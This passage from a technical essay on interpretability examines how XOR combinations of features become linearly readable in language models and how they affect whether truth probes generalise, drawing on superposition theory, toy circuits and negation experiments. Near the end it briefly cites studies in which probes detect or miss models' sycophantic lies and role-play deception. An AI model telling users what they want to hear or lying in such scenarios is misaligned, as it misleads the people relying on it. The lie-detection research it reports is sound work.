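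The proof that nearly this many are necessary has to cover every choice of directions and probes. It uses a table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature, scaled so that every probe responds to its own feature with strength 1. If all other entries were small, the table would have a high rank, but its rank cannot exceed d. When d is too small, any large group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes noticeably. There are then so many such pairs that some probe must respond to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, and the probe fails on a text with exactly those k features active.

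The same lower limit applies to features that are either true or false, where the probe must put each text on the correct side of a threshold. Garg and colleagues also show that passing the probe's output through a ReLU, or any other function that never reverses the order of its inputs, doesn't improve the scaling.

Vompa considers how many dimensions are enough if we don't need to protect against the worst set of active features. The directions are random and the active features are chosen without regard to them, so much of the interference cancels and the total error is about √(k/d) instead of k/√d. This reduces the required number of dimensions from about k² to about k, again apart from the logarithm. The guarantee is weaker than one for all sets, because a million features have about 10^442 possible sets of 100, and some of those sets may still produce errors for the same directions.

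The constants make a considerable difference. Vompa's formula without noise is

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

where δ is the probability that the error exceeds ε for at least one feature. With m = 10^6, k = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, it gives about 15,300 dimensions rather than 1,380. In 5,120 dimensions, the formula covers about 33 active features. This is a sufficient condition, so a model might manage more. But the formula assumes random directions, whereas in practice features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions.

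These results show that the number of active features matters much more than the total number. Increasing m from a million to a billion with k fixed at 100 raises k log m by only 50%. Doubling k instead doubles k log m and roughly quadruples the worst-case linear requirement. Adding XORs to the list of features could therefore be harmless if few of them were true at once.

### How many XORs are true at once

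In fact, a great many are true at once. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 features are active. A pairwise XOR is true when one of its features is active and the other is not, which happens for 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs. An AND is true only when both are active, which happens for 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The difference becomes larger when we combine more features:

| Features combined | Combinations | XORs true | ANDs true |
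|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 9,900 | 45 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 4,895,670 | 120 |
| any number from 1 to 1,000 | 2^1000 − 1 | 2^999 | 1,023 |

In the last row, where a single feature counts as a combination of one, half of all parities are true whenever at least one feature is active. This is because each combination that lacks a given active feature can be paired with the same combination plus that feature, and exactly one parity in each pair is true.

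If the model stored each pairwise XOR as a separate feature, with a random direction of the same length as those of the basic features, the total interference from k active features in d dimensions would be about √(k/d). In 5,120 dimensions, this is about 0.04 with only the 10 basic features active, and about 0.10 if we add the 45 true ANDs. If we add the 9,900 true XORs instead, it rises to about 1.4, which is larger than the signal of 1 that a probe has to detect. The model could store all pairwise ANDs this way, but not all pairwise XORs.

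Making the XORs less salient, by shortening their directions, could protect the basic features. If the directions were a tenth as long, the XORs would add interference of only about 0.14 to the reading of a basic feature. But the signal for each XOR would also fall to 0.1, which is less than the interference, so half a million separately stored XORs would still not be readable.

### Why XORs may still be readable

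The capacity limits do not rule out readable XORs, because XORs are not independent features. Those limits assume that any set of k features can be active together. But the basic features determine the values of the XORs, so most sets of XORs can never all be true at once. For example, a⊕b, b⊕c and a⊕c cannot all be true, because a, b and c each have only two possible values, so at least two of them must match.

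There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 active features from 1,000, so 78 bits are enough to specify which ones are active. Specifying an arbitrary set of 9,900 true XORs among 499,500 would take about 70,000 bits. A decoder that can perform any computation needs only the 78 bits, because it can identify the 10 active features and calculate every XOR from them.

Linear probes cannot do this calculation, but they may not need a separate direction for each XOR either. If the model stores the basic features and the pairwise ANDs, a probe can use a⊕b = a + b − 2ab to combine the readings of a, b and ab. In our example, 55 stored features would then be active instead of 9,910. If each of the three readings has an error of at most ε, the combined reading has an error of at most 4ε, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the correct XOR if ε is less than 1/8.

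The same method becomes impractical for large parities. A three-way XOR also requires the triple product, and the XOR's error can reach 13ε. For an n-way XOR, the maximum error is ε(3^n − 1)/2, which is 29,524ε for ten features. Each product would have to be extremely accurate for the sum to be reliable. Pairwise XORs could therefore be readable in a model where large parities are not.

If features are rare enough, the probe doesn't even need the ANDs. When at most one of a and b is active, a⊕b equals a + b. If 10 of 1,000 features are active at random in each text, a given pair is active together in only one text out of 11,100. A probe for "a or b" would therefore classify the XOR correctly in more than 99.99% of texts, even if the model had computed nothing new. For such features, high accuracy on ordinary texts isn't evidence that the model stores the XOR. This can't explain Marks's own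 result, because both features were true in a quarter of his texts.

### If only pairs are readable

With pairwise XORs alone, 1,000 basic features become 500,500 readable ones. This growth is quadratic rather than exponential, and how serious it is depends on what researchers want to do.

If a model computes XORs only of pairs of features, the search for a belief probe is much smaller. Suppose 200 features are constant in the training data and truth is a basic feature. Pairwise XORs then add only 200 candidates of the form t⊕b, instead of about 10^60, and researchers could test each one on texts where b has the other value. There could be even fewer candidates if truth is itself the XOR of two basic features, as it may be in Marks's statements about cities, because t⊕b would then be a three-way XOR and might not be readable.

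There may also be fewer pairs to consider. One reader of the post predicted that the most salient features appear in more XORs, and thought the features in Marks's experiments were probably all among the top 50 or so. Fifty features form only 1,225 pairs. Marks said he would be surprised if the truth of a statement were among the 50 most salient features, though he thought it might be in a somewhat larger group.

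XOR features would make a complete catalogue of a model's features much harder to produce. A computer examining one feature per second would need less than six days for the 499,500 pairwise XORs of 1,000 features. A million basic features have about 500 billion pairs, which would take nearly 16,000 years at the same speed. To catalogue that many, researchers would need a way to recognise XORs without examining them one by one.

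## Why would a network make XORs readable that it never uses?

Shah sorted the possible explanations into two classes. In *incidental* explanations, XORs become readable as a side effect of other computations. In *utility* explanations, networks learn to compute XORs because logical combinations of features often help predict the next token. He expected both to be true to some extent. The difference matters for interpretability because incidental XORs should be faint and mostly limited to pairs of features, while useful XORs could be as prominent as any other feature.

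### Interference between computations

Hoagy, a reader of Marks's post, suggested that the network computes *a* slightly differently when *b* is present, rather than computing the XOR separately. If the difference is systematic, the activation vector contains a small multiple of *ab*, which is enough for a linear probe to read the XOR.

This could happen in attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. A head divides its attention among the earlier positions in shares that add up to 1, and copies information from each position in proportion to its share. Suppose that a and b are each true when a certain word is present, and that a head gives equal weight to the word for a, the word for b and the rest of the text. If only a is true, its word gets half of the attention. If both are true, it gets a third. The head therefore writes a with a strength of

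a/2 − ab/6

If another head ignores b and writes a at full strength in a different direction, a probe can subtract the first head's output from half of the second's to get ab/6. To compute the XOR, a + b − 2ab, the probe has to scale that difference by a factor of 12, which also multiplies its noise by 12. An XOR that arises this way would have the low salience that Marks observed.

Hoagy expected neurons that serve both features to interfere in a similar way, although he wasn't sure exactly how. He saw such messiness as a side effect of fitting more computation into the same number of layers.

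Marks gave the most weight to another incidental explanation. If a is whether the first name is Michael and b is whether the last name is Jordan, a feature such as "is Michael Jordan" supplies ab directly. No such feature exists for has_alice and has_not, but the model may compute many useful features that each correlate slightly with ab, beyond their correlation with a and b. A probe could combine these weak signals.

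This explanation requires many such features. Suppose each one rises by 0.1 when ab is true and has independent noise of 0.5. If a probe averages K of them and scales the average so that it rises by 1 when ab is true, the noise is 5/√K, and the noise in the XOR is twice that. With 1,600 features, the XOR noise is 0.25 and the probe classifies about 98% of texts correctly. Marks's probes did better, so there would have to be more features or less noise. He thought either would be surprising for two arbitrary features, but he found the other explanations even less convincing.

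### Random networks and redundant features

A deep network applies so many non-linear steps that some direction might encode the XOR by chance. Fabien Roger, another reader, tested this on artificial data. He passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten randomly initialised ReLU networks with skip connections, which add each network's input to its output. XORs of the input coordinates did not become readable until he made the input very redundant by building each vector from many copies of a shorter one.

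Counting the pairs explains the difference. If a vector has 1,000 independent coordinates, it has 499,500 pairs of coordinates, and the XORs of different pairs are uncorrelated. A probe that reads 1,000 dimensions can form only about 1,000 independent combinations, so it can account for at most 0.2% of the variance of an average XOR. The weights are random, so no pair has an advantage, and the same limit holds for practically every pair. But if the 1,000 coordinates are 50 copies of 20 values, there are only 190 distinct pairs, and all their XORs could fit in the 1,000 dimensions.

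Random non-linear steps did not make the XOR readable in either Marks's control with shuffled weights or Roger's test without redundancy. Roger's other result suggests that the control may have missed the effect of redundancy. Training could lead LLaMA-2-13B to store has_alice in many places, and shuffling the weights would destroy this redundancy and make the XOR unreadable. The XOR would then still be a side effect, and training would matter only because it makes features redundant. Roger thought that features in transformers are often very redundant, though perhaps not redundant enough for this. Neither experiment measured the redundancy in LLaMA-2-13B, so this explanation remains open.

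### Computing functions before they are needed

The feature has_alice⊕has_not has no apparent use, which is a problem for explanations based on utility. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, suggested that having many XORs available could be useful even if most of them never are. The early layers have little information about what the task will require, so it could help to compute many complicated functions at the start and let later layers select the ones that suit the text. Gwern compared this to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network computes many functions of its input and training adjusts only the final readout.

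If this idea is right, speculative XORs should disappear from a model whose predictions are nearly perfect, unless they have a clear use. They should also be rarer in models trained to be sparse or to imitate a larger model, since both kinds of training discourage unnecessary computation. Removing the XORs should make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. Nobody in the discussion reported testing these predictions.

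Marks sketched a similar possibility, in which layers 0 to 5 compute XORs indiscriminately and later layers compute new features only when there is a reason to. This would explain has_alice⊕has_not, because both components depend on single words that are available from the start. But it would not necessarily explain has_alice⊕label, because the model has to compute whether a statement is true before it can combine the result with another feature.

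### XORs of more than two features

To explain why basic features are more salient than XORs, Shah proposed a *decay postulate*: the more basic features an incidental XOR combines, the weaker the effect. The attention head above behaves in this way. If a third word, for c, competes for the same attention, the share for a falls to a quarter when all three are present, and the head writes

a/2 − ab/6 − ac/6 + abc/12

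The triple product has half the coefficient of each pairwise product, and a three-way XOR requires four times the triple product, while a two-way XOR requires only twice the pairwise product. Even if other heads let the probe subtract the pairwise products, it has to multiply what remains by 48, compared with 12 for a two-way XOR. For a four-way XOR, the factor is 160.

Shah argued that training never develops the computation for three-way XORs because they are much less useful than two-way ones. Marks replied that the two-way XORs in his experiments were already useless. If a model has learned to compute XORs whether or not they are useful, usefulness can't explain why it stops at pairs. To stop there, it would need some way to mark a⊕b as derived, so that it didn't combine a⊕b with c.

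Shah suggested a narrower procedure, in which a model might combine all sorts of features with has_not because "not" reverses the meaning of many statements. This would produce many useless pairwise XORs but no three-way ones. Marks found the idea sensible but said that has_true⊕has_banana, which involves no negation, was a clearer example of a useless XOR.

Marks also doubted that incidental explanations could account for highly salient XORs. Shah agreed, and attributed their salience to their usefulness. The has_not⊕label direction that Vicidomini found fits this view, since it is both prominent and useful for judging statements. Marks had wondered whether a model would have to keep track of which features are basic in order to make them more salient. Shah thought it wouldn't need a separate record, because training would devote more of the model's limited weight size to useful features,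 which would give them larger activations.

The participants did not spell out every prediction, but their explanations suggest the following:

| Explanation | Three-way XORs | Early layers | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference between computations | much weaker than pairwise | readable once both features have passed through the same heads or neurons | readable, since features have to share more |
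| Pooling of weak correlations | weaker, unless many features correlate with abc | weak, since the model has computed few features | weak, since there are fewer features to pool |
| Computation before it is needed | no reason to stop at pairs | strongest | rare, since there is little spare capacity |

The weak result for Pythia-70M fits the pooling explanation better than the interference explanation. Hoagy had predicted accuracy above 50% in small models, but an OR probe can achieve that without any interaction between the features.

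Marks treated has_alice⊕label as one of the XORs that an explanation should cover, but it may not test the decay postulate. If label is derived from has_not and the fact about the city, has_alice⊕label is a three-way XOR. However, truth is useful enough that the model may represent it as a basic feature by layer 14, and has_alice⊕label would then combine only two basic features.

### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

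Both classes of explanation assume that a network can produce a great many interactions between features using few resources. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how it could. The paper's task has *m* true-or-false inputs, of which only a few are true at once. A single layer of neurons must produce outputs from which a linear probe can read the AND of any pair. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 inputs would take 499,500 neurons.

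In their construction, each neuron instead reads a small random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of those inputs are true. To read the AND of inputs 1 and 2, the probe averages all neurons that read both. With 10,000 neurons, each reading any given input with probability 0.05, there are about 25 such neurons. If only inputs 1 and 2 are true, each of the 25 outputs 1. If only inputs 1 and 3 are true, just the ones that also read input 3 output 1, so the average is about 0.05 instead of 0. Because each neuron reads many pairs, the same 10,000 neurons cover all 499,500 pairs.

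If every input has its own coordinate, the number of neurons needed for a fixed accuracy grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, a single layer needs about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The construction also extends to larger groups. To keep 25 neurons for every group of three inputs, we have to raise the probability from 0.05 to about 0.14, and for every group of four, to about 0.22. Raising the probability also makes unrelated inputs more likely to interfere, which fits the decay postulate.

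Random weights can do the same job without any design. Take neurons with no bias whose weights are +1 or −1 at random, and suppose that no inputs other than a and b are true. We divide the neurons into those whose two weights have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs:

| True inputs | Average output, same sign | Average output, opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
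| one of a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When both inputs are true, two positive weights give an output of 2, two negative weights give 0, and opposite weights cancel to 0. The difference between the averages is therefore exactly ab. Hänni and colleagues prove a general version for normally distributed weights. If few inputs are true at once and the layer is wide enough, a random layer makes every pairwise AND readable. In a preliminary experiment, they trained only the readout of a network whose first layer was random and frozen. The errors on XORs and ANDs were about as small as with a trained first layer, though the researchers considered this weak evidence.

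They suggest the theorem could explain Marks's result. It doesn't conflict with Roger's negative result, because his inputs were not sparse. Every coordinate was +1 or −1, so all of them contributed at once. The shuffled version of LLaMA-2-13B is harder to reconcile with the theorem, since a short statement contains few words and so is a sparse input. The theorem gives no constants and does not cover attention, so we can't use it to predict how large the interaction should have been. Training must have added something, such as a stronger or more redundant signal for the two features at the final full stop.

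An AND alone doesn't require a new layer, because a probe can apply a threshold to the sum of two features. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate how many dimensions are needed to do this for all pairs at once. If features have random directions and k of the m features are active, the number is between 2 and 16 times k log m when k is very small compared with m. The factor depends on the threshold and on whether one limits the expected number of errors or the chance of any error. XORs can't be read this way, so they still depend on the non-linear layer.

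### The cost of computing a chosen list

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ particular ANDs with both inputs and outputs in superposition. They also give a construction that uses about √m′ · log m′ neurons.

The lower limit again comes from counting. Different lists of ANDs require different weights, and there are so many possible lists that specifying one takes about m′ log m′ bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least on the order of m′ log m′, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors, this is about two million for n = 5,120, roughly the number of pairs among two thousand features.

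*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares this nearly quadratic capacity with that of the deep networks of Hänni and colleagues, in which d neurons per layer can emulate a logical circuit about d^1.5 wide. The larger capacity depends on a threshold after each stage, which stops small errors from building up.

The limit concerns how much information the weights must hold to determine which ANDs the network computes, so it does not apply to ANDs that are merely readable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the result in terms of a family of tasks, where a network of fixed depth that can compute any task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the outputs. The all-pairs task covers every pair, so the network's weights do not have to specify a list. The probe's weights specify which pair to read, and they do not count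 as part of the network. A network can therefore make far more interactions readable than it could compute as separate features for its later layers.

### A trained circuit for ANDs that also gives XORs

Training might not find the circuits that theorists construct. Adam Newgas examined this in *Compressed Computation* by training small networks on the all-pairs task. The main setting had 100 inputs, exactly three of them true at a time, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Each input had its own coordinate. Because most pairs are false in any example, he adjusted the training loss so that pairs with zero, one and two true inputs counted equally.

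The networks did not learn the sparse subsets of the theoretical construction. Every neuron read every input, with one of two weights, and the choice between them appeared random. Typical values were 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, v₁ and v₂, the neurons therefore fall into four classes:

| Class | Weight for v₁ | Weight for v₂ | Share of neurons |
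|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56.25% |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 18.75% |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 18.75% |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 6.25% |

Each neuron adds its weights for the true inputs to a bias of 0.05 and applies a ReLU to the total. For example, when both inputs are true, a neuron in B1 has a total of 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.1 and outputs zero. If we ignore the other 98 inputs, the outputs are:

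| v₁ | v₂ | A | B1 | B2 | C | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns are weighted sums of the four before them:

AND = 4(A + C − B1 − B2)

XOR = (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C

In the first row, the XOR formula gives (20/3) × 0.1 − (40/3) × 0.05 = 0. In the second and third rows, one of the B classes outputs 0.15 and the other outputs 0, so the result is (20/3) × 0.15 = 1. In the last row, B1, B2 and C are all zero, so the result is 0. The four columns of outputs are linearly independent, so each of the sixteen Boolean functions of v₁ and v₂ can be written as a weighted sum of them.

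The single feature v₁ is also readable:

v₁ = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C

The paper prints this formula with B1 and B2 swapped, which gives v₂ instead. It also misprints the share of class C, which should be 0.25² = 6.25%.

The other inputs hardly change the result on average. When exactly three inputs are true, as in training, and the outputs are averaged over many neurons in each class, the AND formula gives 1.05 if both v₁ and v₂ are true and 0 otherwise. The XOR formula gives about 1.31 if exactly one is true and 0 otherwise. A threshold of 0.65 still separates the two cases.

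### Why a probe favours the basic feature

The XOR requires larger weights. The norm of the four weights in each formula (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 6.8 for v₁, 8 for the AND and 16.3 for the XOR. The gap is wider if we count the weights on individual neurons, because the XOR formula relies most heavily on class C, which is the smallest, so each neuron in C needs a large weight. By this measure, the XOR's norm is about 3.5 times that of v₁.

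Larger weights amplify interference. When v₁ and v₂ are both false and three other inputs are true, the readings for v₁ and the XOR should both be zero. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, they scatter around zero by about 0.09 for v₁ and 0.31 for the XOR.

Researchers usually train probes with regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. Suppose v₂ is false in all the training data, so that v₁ and v₁⊕v₂ have the same value for every example. Both formulas fit the labels, but with a penalty on squared weights, the XOR formula costs almost six times as much. The cheapest exact fit to the four class averages is neither of the two:

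(10/3)(A + B1 − B2 − C)

In the training data, this equals v₁. When v₂ is true, it gives 0 if v₁ is false and 0.83 if v₁ is true, so a threshold of 0.5 still reads v₁ correctly. A readable XOR therefore need not mislead a probe in this circuit. Newgas notes that the preference can reverse for some mixtures of the two weights if the penalty is on absolute values instead of squares.

### How far the toy model applies

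The circuit shows that one set of neurons can make XORs readable for every pair without being trained on any XOR, which supports the incidental explanations. The exact weights are not essential. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern. Using two fixed weights lowered the error only by a constant factor.

The sharing also makes the trained circuit more accurate than the sparse construction when few inputs are true, because each reading averages over all the neurons instead of a small subset. By his approximate calculation, the variance of a reading is on the order of s²/d for the trained circuit, where s is the number of true inputs and d the number of neurons. For the sparse construction, it falls only as 1/√d. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours spreading a computation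 across many neurons. If language models compute useful ANDs in this way, they also compute the interactions for useless pairs.

It is unknown whether language models do this. The toy model's inputs are exactly true or false, occur independently and don't overlap, whereas a language model's features may be graded, correlated and in superposition. The toy network also has no attention, but in Marks's experiments the information had to move from earlier words to the final full stop. The circuit also depends on sparsity. Once about ten of the 100 inputs were true, training began to produce other solutions. One of these added the two inputs and multiplied the sum by 0.4, and no XOR can be read from that result.

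The same method could in principle produce three-way XORs, using eight classes of neurons instead of four. But the rarest class would contain only about 16 of the 1,000 neurons, and Newgas expects the error to grow quickly with the number of inputs. That expectation agrees with the decay postulate, although he did not measure three-way XORs.

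## Do XOR directions stop probes from generalising?

Under RAX, the XORs of all readable features are readable too. Marks also argued that, if so, a linear probe should fail as soon as any feature that was constant in its training data changes. A truth probe trained on statements about cities would then do no better than chance on statements about chemistry. In practice, probes often work on new kinds of text, and they get worse gradually as the texts become less like the training data. Marks therefore had evidence for RAX, but one of its apparent consequences did not match how probes behave.

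### The effect of a single XOR

This argument is easier to follow with true written as +1 and false as −1. Then a⊕b equals a when b is false and −a when b is true.

Suppose a model stores a with strength α along one direction and a⊕b with strength γ along a perpendicular direction. We train a probe for a on texts where b is always false. Texts where a is true then lie around (α, γ), and texts where a is false lie around (−α, −γ). If the noise is equal in every direction, the most accurate linear probe points from one centre to the other, so its weights are proportional to α and γ. If the model also has a direction for b, the probe gives it no weight, because b doesn't vary in training.

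Multiplying the weights by the coordinates gives the probe's reading:

b false, as in training: α·αa + γ·γa = (α² + γ²)a

b true: α·αa − γ·γa = (α² − γ²)a

Marks considered the case where a and a⊕b are equally strong. When b is true, the reading is then zero and the probe is right half the time. If a is twice as strong as a⊕b, the reading falls from 5γ² to 3γ², so the probe keeps 60% of its margin.

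Whether a smaller margin causes errors depends on the noise. The table shows the accuracy for γ = 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 along each direction. The last column is for a probe that ignores the XOR. Its accuracy doesn't depend on b.

| α | Margin kept when b flips | Accuracy, b false | Accuracy, b true | Accuracy of a probe for a alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −60% | 86.8% | 25.1% | 69.1% |
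| 1 | 0% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 98.7% | 91.0% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

With α = 2, the XOR raises training accuracy by one percentage point but lowers accuracy by almost seven points when b flips. With α = 0.5, the probe relies mostly on the XOR, so it gets three-quarters of the new texts wrong.

### What Marks and Shah each got right

Marks knew that a less salient XOR would harm generalisation less, but he thought the argument would still hold to a degree. Shah saw two ways the probe could still generalise. It might learn a direction that is almost entirely *a*, or it might learn a mixture of *a* and the XOR and still classify every text correctly, because the signal from *a* outweighs the reversed signal from the XOR.

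The derivation doesn't support Shah's first suggestion. When a is twice as strong as the XOR, the XOR still gets half as much weight as a. But the damage shrinks quickly as the difference in strength grows, because a weak XOR has both a small weight and a small signal. If a is ten times as strong, the probe loses only 2% of its margin.

His second suggestion is correct when there is little noise. If we reduce the noise from 1 to 0.25 in the case α = 2, the probe misclassifies fewer than one text in ten million after b flips. So Shah was right that the accuracy need not fall, even though the XOR always reduces the margin, as Marks said.

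A feature's salience alone does not guarantee that a probe for it will transfer. Suppose α = 2 and γ = 1 as before, but the noise along the XOR direction is only half as large as along the direction for a. Both directions now separate true from false equally well. The most accurate probe on the training data gives the XOR twice the weight of a, so its output is zero when b flips. Regularisation would discourage such a large weight on the XOR, as it did in Newgas's toy circuit.

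The argument also depends on which XORs are readable. Suppose 200 features are constant in the training data, and the XOR of each with a is as strong as a. The training signal then has 201 equal parts, one from a and one from each XOR. If one of the 200 features flips, one part changes sign and the signal falls from 201 to 199. The probe reaches chance only when about half of the 200 features have flipped.

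If all the multi-way XORs are also readable, and equally strong, flipping a single feature is enough to make the probe fail, because each XOR that includes that feature then cancels the matching XOR without it. Marks's prediction that a probe fails after the slightest change therefore depends on multi-way XORs. A model with a few thousand dimensions has room for all of them only if very few features vary freely. With only pairwise XORs, the probe's performance should decline gradually as more features change, which is what Marks said researchers usually see.

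### Is this just a spurious correlation?

Probes and other trained systems often fail because two features are correlated in training but not afterwards. Shah thought XORs were an example of this familiar problem. Marks thought they were a new kind of problem, because b can make a probe fail even though it is constant in training and so can't be correlated with a.

Shah's example was a game from his earlier research, in which an agent collects shields to protect itself from monsters. A monster was almost always present during training, and the agent failed to adapt when there were none. Marks replied that this agent had learned an ordinary correlation between having shields and getting a high score. He predicted that if shields had been useless in training, the agent would have ignored them, whether or not monsters were present. He was instead worried about an agent learning to value "exactly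 one of *a monster is present* and *the score is high*".

Shah is right mathematically that a⊕b is perfectly correlated with a whenever b is constant, and Marks accepted this description. Marks's point is that researchers could compare every known feature with the label, one at a time, and find nothing wrong, because the correlation involves a combination of features.

Researchers can keep a probe for a from relying on a⊕b by varying b independently of a in the training texts. If b is also true in half of the texts, a⊕b is uncorrelated with a, so giving a⊕b weight doesn't help the probe predict a. This works no matter how salient the XOR is, but only if researchers know which features to vary.

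### Truth probes and the word "not"

Marks's data on cities allow two tests of the argument. A truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on statements beginning with "Bob:", but a probe trained on statements without "not" did much worse on negated statements.

The relevant XOR is has_alice⊕label in the first test and has_not⊕label in the second. Marks's plots of the principal components concern has_alice⊕has_not, so they don't show how strong either of these is. One reader also doubted that the difference in salience in the plots was large enough to explain why probes transfer. The test results are better evidence, and they suggest that has_alice⊕label is much weaker than label, while has_not⊕label is about as strong as label.

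*Truth is Universal* provides the measurements for negation. It approximates the activation vector of a statement as

μ + τt_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The product τp is has_not⊕label in the +1 and −1 coding. The formula is therefore the one we used above, with truth as a, negation as b, and the lengths of t_G and t_P as α and γ.

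A probe trained only on plain statements can't distinguish τ from τp, so it learns a mixture of the two directions. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 across both plain and negated statements. The AUC for t_P was close to 1 on plain statements but close to 0 on negated ones, where it nearly always ranked false statements above true ones. With negated statements in the training data, the probe transferred to negated statements on other topics and also improved on statements joined by "and" or "or".

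Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on the negated versions. They also measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions accounts for. These shares are proportional to α² and γ², so we can use them to predict how much of the margin should remain:

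| Layer | Share of t_G (α²) | Share of t_P (γ²) | Predicted margin kept | Result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | −58% | AUC near 0 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0% | in transition |
| later middle layers | larger | smaller | positive | good transfer |

The AUC was near 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, although the same probes were almost perfect on plain statements. The formula predicts this reversal and the later recovery. It assumes that the two directions are perpendicular. This seems approximately true at layer 12, since *Truth is Universal* found that they nearly coincide with two principal components.

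Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture whether a sentence contains a negation. That can't be the whole explanation, because a direction encoding only negation could not separate true plain statements from false ones. The results fit the order suggested earlier, in which the model first computes whether the city is in the country named and then accounts for "not".

The negation case therefore shows that an XOR can stop a probe from generalising. But has_not⊕label is a useful XOR, so this case isn't evidence that useless XORs do the same.

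### How far truth probes transfer

The failure on negated statements may not occur in every model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that it depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this with six topics and models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary of the results, truth directions transferred well across simple logical changes such as negation, but less well to question-answering datasets. The study used only one layer per model, and the same probe can go from complete reversal to good transfer within a few layers, so some of the differences between models may come from the choice of layer.

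Other results from Poulis and colleagues are hard to reconcile with Marks's prediction. They trained a probe on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and tested it on plain, negated and combined statements about cities. The average AUC at layer 25 was 0.96. Equations and sentences about cities differ in many features, so if all XORs were readable and equally salient, the AUC should have been about 0.5.

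Their probes did fail on harder tasks, but the signal for truth was weaker there, so XORs are not the obvious reason. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities. Even a probe trained on the five-city statements reached only 0.82, and the activation vectors for true and false statements overlapped heavily.

A change of instructions is closer to what Marks had in mind, because an instruction is constant throughout the training data. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements in a prompt asking whether they are correct. For simple statements about cities, the probes trained with and without the question were almost perpendicular, and accuracy dropped sharply at some layers when a probe trained without the question was tested on statements with it. XORs between truth and the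 presence of the question could produce this pattern, but so could a model that computes truth differently when asked about it.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests a wider range of changes in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four. But they failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, or lies in a setting that inverts the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them. We would expect this if training on varied data removes the unwanted correlations, but the result doesn't show whether those correlations involved XORs. The directions for sycophantic lies and for the other types of truth were also more alike in base models than in chat models, so how well a probe transfers can depend on the model's later training as well as on the probe's data.

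Training on varied data also helps with lies that a model produces itself. *Truth is Universal* trains several probes on equal numbers of plain and negated statements, then tests them on role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. The paper's method, which estimates t_G separately from t_P, was right 94% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression. A probe that just subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones reached 90.5%. The XOR cancels out of this difference when the data is balanced, so most of the improvement doesn't require estimating the XOR direction explicitly.

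### Why contrast-consistent search finds XORs

XORs cause more trouble for methods that look for truth without labels. Collin Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find out what a model knows even when humans can't supply the right answers. It starts with pairs of texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For the texts with "Yes" and those with "No" separately, it subtracts the average activation vector and divides by the standard deviation. It then trains a linear probe, followed by a function that turns the reading into a probability, to minimise the sum over all pairs of

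[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Here p(x⁺) is the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" text, and p(x⁻) is the probability it gives to the "No" text. The first term is zero when these probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalises giving 0.5 to both. The total is zero only if the probe gives 1 to one text and 0 to the other.

Truth meets this condition, but so does the XOR of the answer with any other feature of the question. Suppose the texts are film reviews followed by the label "positive" or "negative" and then a random word, "Banana" or "Shed". Let r be "the review is positive", w "the word is Banana" and l "the label is positive". For two positive reviews, the values are:

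| Pair | r | w | l | r⊕l | w⊕l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| review ending in "Shed" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| review ending in "Banana" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
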